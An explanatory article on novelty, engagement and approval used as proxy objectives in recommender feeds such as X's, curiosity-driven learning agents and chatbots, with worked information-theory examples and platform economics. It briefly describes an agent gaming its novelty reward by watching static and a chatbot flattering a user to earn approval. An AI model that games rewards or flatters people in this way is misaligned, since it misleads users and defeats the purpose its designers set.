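# Novelty-seeking objectives in recommender systems and AI models, and when they stop delivering information

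## What novelty, engagement and informativeness mean

Novelty-seeking objectives are scores that reward a computer system for showing, finding or producing something new or unexpected. Designers build them into recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos and products people see online; learning agents, which are programs that improve by trial and error in a game or simulated world; and language models, which power chatbots. Designers usually use the score as a stand-in for information, because a user who sees a new item, or an agent surprised by an outcome, has probably learned something. They use two related scores in the same way. Engagement measures activity such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits, and approval measures how people rate a chatbot's answers. Each of these scores is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of the one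 they want.

A proxy score can rise in ordinary situations even when the person or agent learns little. A reader sees the headline "Cardiologists now warn against this common breakfast" and clicks to find out which breakfast. The click counts as interest, but the article is about eating too much bacon, which tells the reader little new. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) describes an agent that earns reward for novel experience and explores a maze until it reaches a television showing random static. It stays there because it can never predict the next picture, so the reward keeps coming. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Approval can mislead in a similar way. A man asks a chatbot about his plan to sell the house and open a restaurant, reads that the plan is bold and well thought out, and gives the answer a thumbs-up, though he is probably worse off for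 having read it.

### How a recommender ranks items

Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, write the task as a function f(u, i), the utility of item i to user u. The system computes this value for the available items and shows the highest-scoring ones. Designers cannot observe utility directly, so they have to choose an observable proxy. GroupLens, a news recommender from 1994, used ratings. It predicted how a user would rate an unread article from the ratings of people who had rated past articles similarly. Research has since moved largely to implicit feedback, the record of what people viewed or bought. This record is noisier because a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item, and a missing entry can mean that the user disliked the item or never came across it.

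The feed of X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because the company has published much of the code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release and found four stages. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Models then predict how the user will engage with each post. Next, filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that look unsafe. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements. The release omits several models and settings the code needs, so outsiders can read the procedure but cannot recompute anyone's feed.

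*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives a post's ranking score as a weighted sum, S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k (reply, repost, like and so on) and wₖ is the weight the company puts on that action. In the version X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. On those three actions, a post with a 24% chance of a reply, a 32% chance of a repost and a 48% chance of a like scores 13.5 × 0.24 + 1.0 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 3.80, of which 3.24 comes from the reply. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, the same post would score 1.76. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the 2023 formula also put a high weight on the predicted chance of negative feedback,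 such as a user marking a post "not interested", which counted against the post.

The sum doesn't include truth as an input, but that doesn't mean it favours falsehood as such. The probabilities in the example are close to the averages that Li and Gao's reconstruction of the system predicted for posts linking to low-credibility sites. Posts linking to credible sites, with the same total engagement, scored somewhat higher (4.42 against 3.94). Li and Gao make the narrower objection that, in a sum, a high chance of likes can make up for a low chance of replies, which take more thought.

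Platforms have a good commercial reason to rank by engagement. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with chronological ones, users of the ranked feeds consistently spend more time and are more likely to keep coming back. It is harder to tell whether they get what they want. One way to find out is to ask for their stated preferences, which are what users say they want or value, as opposed to what their clicks suggest. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which researchers surveyed 715 users of X on 19 basic values, then compared the posts in each user's algorithmic feed with those from accounts the user had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values. A survey is also a proxy, since people may describe themselves as they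 would like to be, and a post that offends someone's values can still tell them something true that they needed to know.

Engagement also depends on which activity the platform counts. Suppose it shows two headlines to 1,000 people each. The first gets 80 clicks, but 60 of those readers leave within five seconds. The second gets 40 clicks, and 35 people read to the end. The first has the higher click rate, 8% to 4%, but at most 20 people finish its article, compared with 35 for the second.

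### Novelty and serendipity

Clicks tend to favour what is already popular, so designers of recommenders also measure how unfamiliar their suggestions are. The usual score, which appears in *Multi-Task Learning on Networks* (2021), is log₂(M/d), where M is the number of users and d is the number who have rated the item. This equals minus log₂ of the share of users who have rated it. An item that everyone has rated scores 0 bits, and each halving of that share adds 1 bit, so an item rated by 1 user in 1,024 scores 10 bits. The novelty of a list is the average over its items, so a list of two items, one rated by half the users and the other by 1 in 1,024, scores 5.5 bits.

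The formula measures only how unpopular an item is. A brilliant forgotten book and a corrupted file get the same score, for example 10 bits, if equally few people have opened them.

The standard solution is to measure serendipity, which requires the item to be relevant as well. *News Recommender System* (2020) gives the example of a story that a reader has never heard of, on a topic that doesn't interest him. The story is novel, but it is serendipitous only if he finds it so interesting that he changes his mind about the topic. There is no agreed way to calculate serendipity. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) cites a survey of eight definitions, most of them some mixture of relevance, novelty and unexpectedness. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) quotes a simple definition that multiplies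 unexpectedness by relevance, so an item with unexpectedness 0.9 and relevance 0 scores 0, while one with unexpectedness 0.6 and relevance 1 scores 0.6.

Multiplying by relevance stops a system from raising its score by recommending obscure, irrelevant items. *SPADE* (Vente, Peirsman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a metric designed to prevent this, which gives credit only for recommendations that match items held out from the user's record for testing. But the result depends on how relevance is measured. In the multiplied formula, relevance is 1 if the user interacted with the item, so the breakfast headline is relevant to everyone who clicked on it. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise* instead uses the rating a user gives afterwards, which can show that the item disappointed them.

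### Rewards, and why agents get an extra one

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward that arrives ten steps later is worth about 35% as much.

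An agent that only repeats what has worked so far can settle on a mediocre option. Yuan illustrates this with a gambler facing slot machines whose odds he doesn't know. Suppose machine A pays out 3 times in 10, machine B pays out 6 times in 10, and the gambler tries each once. There is a 12% chance that A pays and B doesn't. If he then always plays the machine with the better record, he will never return to B, because A's average can fall but will always stay above B's, which is zero. To discover that B is better, he needs a reason to try it despite its worse record.

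Most tasks are harder than this because reward is scarce. In some video games the first point comes only after hundreds of correct moves, and an agent that presses buttons at random may never see it, in which case it has nothing to learn from. So engineers add an intrinsic reward, one that the agent computes for itself:

r = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

Here β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. In the count-based version, that reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. With β at 0.1, the agent earns a bonus of 0.1 the first time it enters a room, even if the game gives no points for it. By the hundredth visit the bonus has shrunk to 0.01, so the agent earns a larger bonus in rooms it has visited less often. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describe intrinsic rewards as bridging the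 gaps between task rewards.

Burda and colleagues rewarded something slightly different, surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability an observer gave to what then happened. If a forecaster gives snow a probability of 1 in 8 and it snows, the surprisal is 3 bits; if it stays dry, 0.19 bits. Surprisal and novelty often go together, but they can come apart. A gambler who has seen a double six a hundred times finds nothing novel in another, and yet each one, at odds of 1 in 36, carries 5.2 bits of surprisal. Static on a screen is the extreme case, since no amount of watching makes the next frame easier to predict. (Two further measures, information gain and Bayesian surprise, ask how much an observation changes what the observer believes.)

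Rewarding an agent for surprise works well to make it explore. Burda and colleagues removed the task reward, and the better version of their agent still scored more points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games they tried. They suggest this is because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so finding something new tends to coincide with making progress. If that is right, the result may not carry over to environments that nobody designed for this purpose.

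Recommenders face the gambler's problem as well. A system that learns from clicks learns only about the items it has shown, so a good post by an unknown author may never get its first reader. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post on the code X published in 2026, describes a special route in the feed that can lift one such post to around fifteenth place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the feed has shown it fewer than 1,000 times. Systems use all these devices because feedback on whether something was valuable comes rarely and late, if at all, whereas they can count visits or measure their own prediction errors at every step with very little computation.

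### How a language model learns from text and then from feedback

Engineers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model to lower the surprisal of the token that actually follows. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the surprisal is 1 bit; at 0.9 it is 0.15 bits. This works whether or not the text is true, so a model that predicts text well will also predict a popular misconception if it appears often enough.

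The second stage turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer in each. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that score well. In the common form of the method, only the gap between two scores matters. A gap of 1 corresponds to a prediction that about 73% of judges will prefer the higher-scoring answer. An automatic check can often replace the judges for mathematics and computer code, but not for restaurant advice. A judge who can't tell whether the advice is sound will go by how it reads, so flattery can raise an answer's score.

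### Informativeness and its three conditions

People who come to these systems for information usually want informativeness, which is how far a message moves someone's beliefs towards the truth on a question that matters to them. Logarithms are one way to measure it. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 50% chance that her bridge will be closed tomorrow, and it will be. An official notice raises her estimate to 90%, moving her log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits towards the truth. A false rumour that the closure has been cancelled would instead lower her estimate from 50% to 10%, moving her 2.3 bits away from the truth. A page of random letters would leave her at 50%. Yet the rumour may well be shared the most, and the page of letters is the most novel, since nobody has seen it before.

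A message is informative in this sense only if its content is learnable, true and useful to the receiver. Content is learnable if the receiver can take something from it that applies to other cases or improves a later prediction. Nobody can learn from static, but learnability often depends on the receiver. A lecture in Hungarian is full of structure, but a person who doesn't know the language can't learn from its content. Both the individual sentences and the overall impression they leave have to be true, because a chatbot can flatter the would-be restaurateur with remarks that are each defensible and still leave him with a wrong idea of his chances.

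Usefulness is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on what the person is trying to do, which click logs don't record, and sometimes it only becomes clear months later. The commuter's neighbour, who works from home and never crosses the river, can read the same notice and correctly believe it, but be no better off. Not everything in a feed has to inform, since a reader may have come for a joke. But it is a mistake for a designer to treat the time people spend on jokes, rumours and incomplete headlines as evidence that they are learning something.

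## Why a surprising signal can carry no useful information

Something can surprise an observer because she doesn't yet understand it, or because it is random. Surprisal adds the two together, so rewarding a system for surprisal rewards it for both. Information theory gives an exact way to separate them.

### Splitting surprise into learning and noise

Before an outcome arrives, an observer can work out how much surprisal to expect. She multiplies the surprisal of each possible outcome by the probability she gives it, and adds up the results. This average is the entropy of her prediction, written H(x) for an outcome x. Suppose x depends on something she doesn't know, θ, such as which of two coins a gambler is tossing. Her total uncertainty about x and θ together must come to the same figure whether she finds out θ first or x first:

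H(θ) + H(x | θ) = H(x) + H(θ | x)

Here H(x | θ) is the average uncertainty about x that remains once she knows θ, and H(θ | x) is the reverse. Rearranging gives

H(x) = [H(θ) − H(θ | x)] + H(x | θ)

The part in square brackets is the expected information gain, or how much seeing x should reduce her uncertainty about θ. The last term is noise, the surprisal she would still expect if she knew θ. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, uses the same equation to separate epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data there is.

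If an observer knows that a coin is fair, each toss carries 1 bit of surprisal, all of it noise, because she has nothing left to learn about the coin. Suppose she instead has a bent coin that she knows lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her forecast for the first toss is still 50%, so the surprisal is still 1 bit. But if she knew which way the coin was bent, she would expect only 0.47 bits of surprisal per toss. The other 0.53 bits are information gain about the direction of the bend.

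Suppose the bent coin lands heads. She now gives the heads-heavy version a 90% probability, so her probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The expected surprisal of the next toss falls to 0.68 bits, of which 0.21 bits is information gain.

| What the observer knows | Expected surprisal of the next toss (bits) | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
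| The coin is bent, no tosses yet | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| The coin is bent, one head so far | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| The coin is bent, two heads so far | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The coin is bent, and which way | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

Over 1,000 tosses, the bent coin should produce about 470 bits of surprisal. At most 1 of those bits is about the coin, since settling a question with two equally likely answers takes only 1 bit. The fair coin produces 1,000 bits, and she learns nothing from them. An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore does better by tossing the fair coin. For learning agents in general, *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) points out that even with infinite experience, a reward equal to expected surprisal settles at the entropy of the outcome, which is above zero wherever the world is random.

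Agents that predict images often use squared error in place of surprisal, which has the same problem. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) split the average squared error into noise, bias (the error in the model's average prediction) and variance (the error from having learned from one limited sample). A curious agent should look for variance, because experience can reduce it, but the agent observes only the total error. Suppose the error in one room is 9 points of noise, while the error in another is 1 point of noise and 8 points that the agent could reduce by learning. The agent observes an average squared error of 9 in both rooms, and can't tell from that figure which room it could learn more from.

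What counts as noise also depends on the learner. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of the digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical learner even though a very short program computes all of them. Engineers usually estimate information gain from disagreement between several trained models, and this can miss a pattern that none of the models has learned. If one model gives heads a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the estimate is the 0.53 bits in the table. If every model gives each possible next digit of π a probability of 10%, the estimate is zero, although the models still have a great deal to learn. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether the two parts add up when data are limited, since a model's estimate of the noise depends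 on how much the model has learned. The equation is exact for an observer whose hypotheses include the truth, but for a trained network it is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one.

### Rewarding changes in belief instead

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's information theory to rate an experiment by how much it should reduce a scientist's uncertainty about an unknown quantity, given what she believed beforehand. This measure is the bracketed term above. Its value depends on which unknown she cares about. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) compares Lindley's measure with a similar one for predicting future observations. The two can differ. The first toss of the bent coin carries 0.53 bits about which way the coin is bent but only 0.32 bits about how the next toss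 will land.

Lindley's measure is an average taken before the result is in. For a single observation, Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed Bayesian surprise, the distance between an observer's beliefs after the observation and before it:

S = Σ P(θ | x) × log₂[P(θ | x) / P(θ)]

The sum is over the hypotheses θ. For the first head from the bent coin, it is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. The average Bayesian surprise over all possible outcomes equals the expected information gain.

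A rare event can score zero on this measure. If two rival theories each gave an event a probability of 1 in 1,000, its surprisal is 10 bits, but the observer has no more reason than before to prefer either theory. Her beliefs change according to the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one theory made the event than the other did. In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) argues that any valid measure of the information in an experiment amounts to a measure of how much these ratios vary. Itti and Baldi illustrate the difference with a shower of randomly coloured pixels, which keeps setting off detectors of colour and motion but soon stops changing what the observer expects.

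Itti and Baldi also tested whether people look at what is surprising in this sense. They tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of gaze shifts landed on places with above-average Bayesian surprise. The measure predicted gaze about 60% better than the local entropy of the image did. This is evidence about attention to colours, edges and movement. The computer model behind the measure contained no information about what the viewers believed, so the result can't show that they were learning about the news or sport on the screen.

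Bayesian surprise measures any change in belief, including a change towards doubt. Suppose the bent coin lands heads and then tails. The tail moves the observer's belief from 90% back to 50%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.74 bits, and leaves her as unsure as when she started. Such changes reduce uncertainty only on average.

Computing a distance between beliefs requires a system that holds explicit beliefs, but many learning agents have only a model that makes predictions. In 1990, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding such an agent whenever its model predicted wrongly. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out the flaw in this design, which researchers now call the noisy-TV problem, and proposed rewarding the expected improvement of the model instead. He tested the new agent in a simulated world of 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. Its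 errors on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than those of an agent that explored at random. He did not report a comparison with the 1990 design, so the experiment shows that directed curiosity can beat random search but does not test his argument against rewarding error.

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, restated the idea in terms of compression. If C is the number of bits a learner needs to store everything it has observed so far, then

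learning progress = C(old model) − C(new model)

with both models tested on the same observations. An agent that sits in a dark room can already compress its experience almost completely, and an agent that watches white noise will never compress it at all, so neither earns anything for staying. A physicist who discovers how apples fall can describe every falling apple more briefly than before and earns a great deal.

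In a recent version, Hou, An and Du (*Beyond Noisy-TVs*, 2025) define the reward as the expected logarithm of the prediction error before the model's last update minus the logarithm of the current error. With base-2 logarithms, the reward is 1 if the error falls from 8 to 4, and 0 if the model is watching static and the error stays at 100. Under simplifying assumptions, including noise that follows a bell curve, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

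Estimating progress from a falling error has a weakness that these proofs don't remove. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, note that a model's error can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, or rise briefly before it improves. An agent that watches only the error would conclude during the flat stretch that it had nothing to learn, and might leave just before the breakthrough. (The algorithms that try to get round this belong with the noisy-TV experiments.)

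### Why information gain does not guarantee truth

All these measures compare a learner's beliefs or predictions with its earlier ones, without using the facts as a separate input. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that his bank is about to fail. The bank is sound, but a convincing false report raises his estimate to 90%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂(1/9), or about 2.5 bits. The probability he gives to the truth has fallen from 90% to 10%, so he is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, worse off on the logarithmic measure of accuracy used for the commuter and her bridge. If the bank really had been failing, a true report that raised his estimate by the same amount would have had the same Bayesian surprise but left him 3.2 bits better off.

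Bayesian surprise measures how much the reader now expects the report to have improved his accuracy. By his new beliefs, there is a 90% chance that the report improved his accuracy by 3.2 bits and a 10% chance that it reduced his accuracy by the same amount, for an average improvement of 2.5 bits. His estimate is right, on average, if he has judged the source correctly.

A reader who goes from 10% to 90% confident that a bank is failing after seeing a news report must have treated the report as 81 times more likely to appear if the bank was failing than if it was sound. If the outlet prints such stories whether or not the bank is failing, the correct ratio is 1 and the reader should have stayed at 10%. If 10% was a fair estimate, readers like this one lose about 2.5 bits of accuracy on average each time they believe such a story, while a system that scores the change in their beliefs records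 a gain of 2.5 bits.

A model can also make learning progress without gaining reliable information about the world. If it trains on a thousand false stories about banks that share a plot, it will get steadily better at predicting the next one because it is learning the plot, but it won't learn anything reliable about banks.

### When a true fact is worth nothing

A fact can be true and learnable and still not be useful. Decision theorists measure usefulness by the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do if she sees the information before deciding.

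A grower thinks there is a 50% chance of frost tonight. Frost on uncovered vines would cost her £1,000, and covering them costs £200. A reliable forecast will soon move her estimate to either 90% or 10%, with equal chances. It carries 0.53 bits of information, the same as the first toss of the bent coin. Without the forecast, she covers the vines and pays £200. With it, she covers them if the estimate is 90% and leaves them uncovered if it is 10%, accepting an expected loss of £100. Her average cost with the forecast is £150, so the forecast is worth £50 to her.

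Now suppose that covering the vines costs only £50. Even at a 10% chance of frost, the expected loss from leaving them uncovered is £100, so she will cover them whatever the forecast. The forecast is just as accurate and still carries 0.53 bits, but it has no value to her. Reading it takes a few minutes, so she is slightly better off ignoring it.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends deriving the measure of uncertainty from the decision and the loss from getting it wrong. But a designer often doesn't know the decision. The statistician David Blackwell gave a way to compare some sources of information without knowing it. One source is better than another if it serves every possible decision-maker at least as well. By this test, an original forecast is better than a garbled copy of it. But the test can't rank a frost forecast against a report on a bank, because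 a grower needs the forecast and the bank's customer needs the report.

Information gain is easier to defend when nobody knows yet how the knowledge will be used. Lindley meant his measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", and Schmidhuber's agents explore because what they learn may help them earn other rewards later. This may be a reasonable approach for a scientist or a robot in a new building, but it is a weaker basis for choosing what to show someone who has ten minutes to read and a decision to make tonight.

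### What happens when a system selects hard on a proxy

The harm done by a gap between a score and the useful information it is meant to measure also depends on how strongly a system optimizes the score. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Plenty of imperfect measures remain useful as targets, so it is too strong as a general law to say that turning a measure into a target ruins it as a measure.

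Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write a proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is everything else that affects the score. They model optimisation as keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold, and study how the average of G in those cases changes as the threshold rises.

A made-up feed shows how the value of the highest-scoring posts can depend on the score threshold. Suppose 100,000 posts have values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each post's score equals its value, except that 1 post in 1,000 gets an extra 100 points for being outrageous. Outrageous posts are no better or worse on average than others. If the system shows the 1,000 highest-scoring posts, 100 of them are outrageous, with an average value of 5, and the other 900 are the best of the rest, so the overall average is about 9.5. If it shows only the top 100, every one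 is outrageous and the average value falls to 5, the same as picking at random. If outrageous posts had an average value of 1, showing only the top 100 would be worse than picking at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the proxy further is useless, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error ξ, meaning how often it takes extreme values. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme merit, a very high score mostly indicates a large error.

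Majka and El-Mhamdi add that it matters whether the error is related to the goal. In one of their cases, the goal G averages 1, extreme errors are fairly common, and the largest errors tend to occur where G is small. With one choice of settings, the average of G among cases scoring above a threshold m is roughly 1/m² when m is large. At a threshold of 100, that average is about 0.0001, compared with 1 overall, so selecting for high scores has removed almost everything the designer wanted.

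In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ. The average of G then keeps rising with the threshold. When the two are unrelated, it rises by about Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)) for each extra point of M. If the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, that is 0.8 of a point. Among the very highest scores, the proxy can barely distinguish one case from another, but all of them are good, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. A proxy is also safe if its error has a firm limit. If outrage could add at most 1 point to a post's score, the top-scoring post would be at most 1 point less valuable than the best one available.

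Surprisal fits the dangerous pattern because it is the sum of information gain and noise, and the noise can be enormous. An observer can learn only 1 bit from the bent coin, while one frame of black-and-white static at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels carries a million bits of surprisal. A system that searches widely for the highest surprisal will find the static. For clicks or approval, nobody can derive the tail of the error from a formula, so mathematics alone can't show whether they fit the pattern. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

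A designer who doesn't know the tail can still limit how hard the system selects. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even with very little information about the true goal, some proxy improves on current performance if the system's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' Law. In the made-up feed, for example, showing the top 1,000 posts beats both a random choice and the top 100. The theorem guarantees that such a stopping point exists, but a designer who sees only the scores can't tell where it is. In the feed, the average score keeps rising from the top 1,000 posts to the top 100, while the average value falls by almost half.

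## Economic models of platforms that maximise attention

A platform funded by advertising earns money for as long as people keep looking, so attention may be its actual goal rather than a proxy for one. In economic models of what such a platform would choose to show, users can leave whenever they like, so the platform has to give them a reason to stay. Hébert and Zhong (2026) explain in *Engagement Maximization* that a user who gets the most useful content immediately may be satisfied and leave, but one who expects never to get anything useful won't come at all.

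### A user waiting for an answer

Hébert and Zhong work through a small example in the 2022 draft of the same paper. A user has to choose between two options, say two phones. Only one will suit her, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. She gains 1 if she chooses correctly and loses 1 if she doesn't, so a guess is worth 0 on average. She can put off the choice and keep scrolling in the hope of a helpful post, but she loses 2 per unit of time while she does.

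Most posts tell her nothing about the phones. Occasionally one recommends a phone, and the recommendation is right with probability p. The platform decides how often these posts appear and how reliable they are, but she can absorb only so much information per unit of time, so more reliable posts have to be rarer. With entropy H in natural logarithms and her capacity set at 1, the average wait for a helpful post is ln 2 − H(p), which is also the information it carries. Her expected payoff is

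V = (2p − 1) − 2 × [ln 2 − H(p)]

where 2p − 1 is what she expects to gain by following the recommendation, and the rest is the cost of waiting for it.

| Helpful post | Chance it is right | Average wait | Gain from the choice | Cost of waiting | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the user | 73% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Rarer and more reliable | 92% | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
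| Best for the platform | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

If she could design the feed herself, she would choose posts that are right 73% of the time. The platform prefers the rarer posts, because they keep her on the feed almost four times as long. She will still wait for them, since a gain of 0.02 is better than none. Irrelevant posts leave her at 50%, and she can't recover the time she has already waited, so she faces the same choice after each one and keeps waiting. The platform can therefore make the helpful posts slightly rarer still, until waiting is worth exactly as much to her as guessing.

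The user leaves better informed than she would have chosen to be. A recommendation that is right 92% of the time carries 0.58 bits about the phones, against 0.16 bits for one that is right 73% of the time, and nothing she read was false. But she is worse off, because the extra accuracy took more time than it was worth. The harm in this model is delay and excess information, which a test of users' knowledge would not detect. The platform's users would score higher on such a test than people who had designed their own feeds.

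### Why the user ends up with nothing

The result holds for any decision with a finite number of possible answers. Let T be the average time before the user stops, κ the cost of her time and χ the most information she can absorb per unit of time. She could have left at once, so her decision must improve by at least enough to pay for the wait. She also can't have absorbed more than χT. Together these give

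gain from a better decision ≥ κT ≥ (κ/χ) × information absorbed

If the user gains more from the platform's signals than she loses by waiting for them, the platform will make those signals rarer and more decisive until the gain and the loss are equal. She is then no better off than if the platform did not exist. Hébert and Zhong call the method dilution. The platform works out what it wants her to believe when she leaves, delivers all of that information at one random moment, and shows her nothing before then that changes her mind.

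Dilution works even if the user doesn't trust the platform. A platform that promised her a generous amount of information later would be tempted to break that promise, but dilution never offers more than the minimum that will keep her on the platform, so it requires no such promise. Hébert and Zhong prove that a platform that can't commit itself in advance does just as well as one that can.

The proof assumes that the platform knows exactly what the user values, including how much she values her time, and can choose any flow of information she can absorb. It also assumes that the user is rational and understands how informative the feed is on average. The 2022 draft describes perfect knowledge and free choice as what platforms aim to achieve with unlimited data and computing power. Real platforms fall well short of this. A platform that overestimates a user's patience loses her, so it would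 probably have to leave most users some net benefit. The zero in the theorem is therefore better read as a limit than as a forecast.

What the user learns depends on which attention earns money. If the platform earns from all of her attention, it gives her only information relevant to her decision, but more of it than she wants. Hébert and Zhong call this "narrow but deep" and liken it to a rabbit hole. If the platform earns only from attention to irrelevant material, such as disguised advertisements, the feed becomes "broad but noisy". She gets exactly the useful information she would have chosen, mixed with enough irrelevant material to use up her surplus. In the phone example, she would get a recommendation that is right 73% of the time, which on its own would leave her 0.24 better off than guessing. If each unit of time she spends reduces her payoff by 2, the platform can add 0.12 units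 of advertising before she would rather guess.

The same mathematics describes a teacher whose students care only about passing a test. If the teacher wants them to learn as much as possible, she teaches only what is on the test, but more thoroughly than they would have chosen. The students gain nothing from the course by their own standards, yet many people would call this good teaching. Whether the extra time a platform takes from a user is a harm therefore depends on whether we accept her own view of what her time and knowledge are worth.

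If people who lost access to a platform made clearly worse decisions and didn't save enough time to make up for it, that would be evidence against the theory. It also predicts that users leave soon after seeing something that settles their question, so sessions that mostly ended after a run of irrelevant posts would count against it.

### Where the result weakens or reverses

The platform's power comes from being able to change a user's mind in one jump. If evidence can only accumulate gradually, as it might from dozens of short customer reviews, the phone buyer's confidence has to pass through 73% on its way to 92%. At 73%, further waiting isn't worth her time, so she leaves. Hébert and Zhong prove that when evidence is gradual and there are two possible answers, the platform can do no better than give her the feed she would have designed, and she keeps the whole 0.24. With more than two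 answers this need not hold, because the platform can add information about differences that don't affect her choice. A feed of sensational claims, each of which either settles the matter or does nothing, suits the platform much better than a feed of qualified claims that change beliefs gradually.

The outcome also changes if the platform can charge money. It would then offer the phone buyer the post that is right 73% of the time, because she would pay the most for it. The platform could charge up to 0.24, which would leave her with no net benefit, but it would not have to waste her time to make money. The 2022 draft acknowledges that the model leaves out a good reason for free services, that they reach far more people than paid ones.

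Removing the limit on what the user can absorb eliminates the excess but not the delay. The platform could tell her the right phone at once, as she would like, but it withholds the answer for a random time that averages half a unit. Her loss from waiting is 1, the full value of certainty to her. The answer is complete when it comes, so she ends up with the beliefs she wanted.

The draft also considers a cost of time that rises during a session, as it would for someone with a train to catch. If the decision is symmetric, as in the two-phone example, the platform still uses dilution, but the helpful posts become less reliable as time passes, so a user who receives one later makes a worse decision. Hébert and Zhong have not proved this for asymmetric decisions, but they see no reason to expect a different result.

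### When the platform misreads its users

Like Hébert and Zhong, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan ask why people spend so long on platforms while feeling that they gain little. The platform in their model tries to make its users better off, but fails because it infers what they want from what they do. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and both influence what the user does.

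Suppose a man opens a video app and watches ten minutes of cooking advice that he is glad to have, then scrolls for another forty minutes that he regrets. The app logs fifty minutes. Better advice could raise that to sixty, but so could making the other videos harder to stop watching, and a designer who sees only the total can't tell which has happened. Removing the forty minutes he regrets would help him, but it would reduce his logged engagement to ten minutes.

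The model depends on treating the reflective side's preferences as the real ones. This is both a value judgement and a psychological claim, because someone who regrets an evening of watching comedy may have needed to rest. The psychological claim is easier to test. If people who could set their feed and time limit in advance chose roughly what they now do on impulse, the model would have little inner conflict to explain.

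*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows that a platform can fail its users even if they never act on impulse and always pick the best item on offer. This can happen because every click counts as 1, however much the user values the item. On each visit in the model, the platform shows two items and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share p of users and −1 to the rest. If p is 1 in 100, a fan values them at 99.

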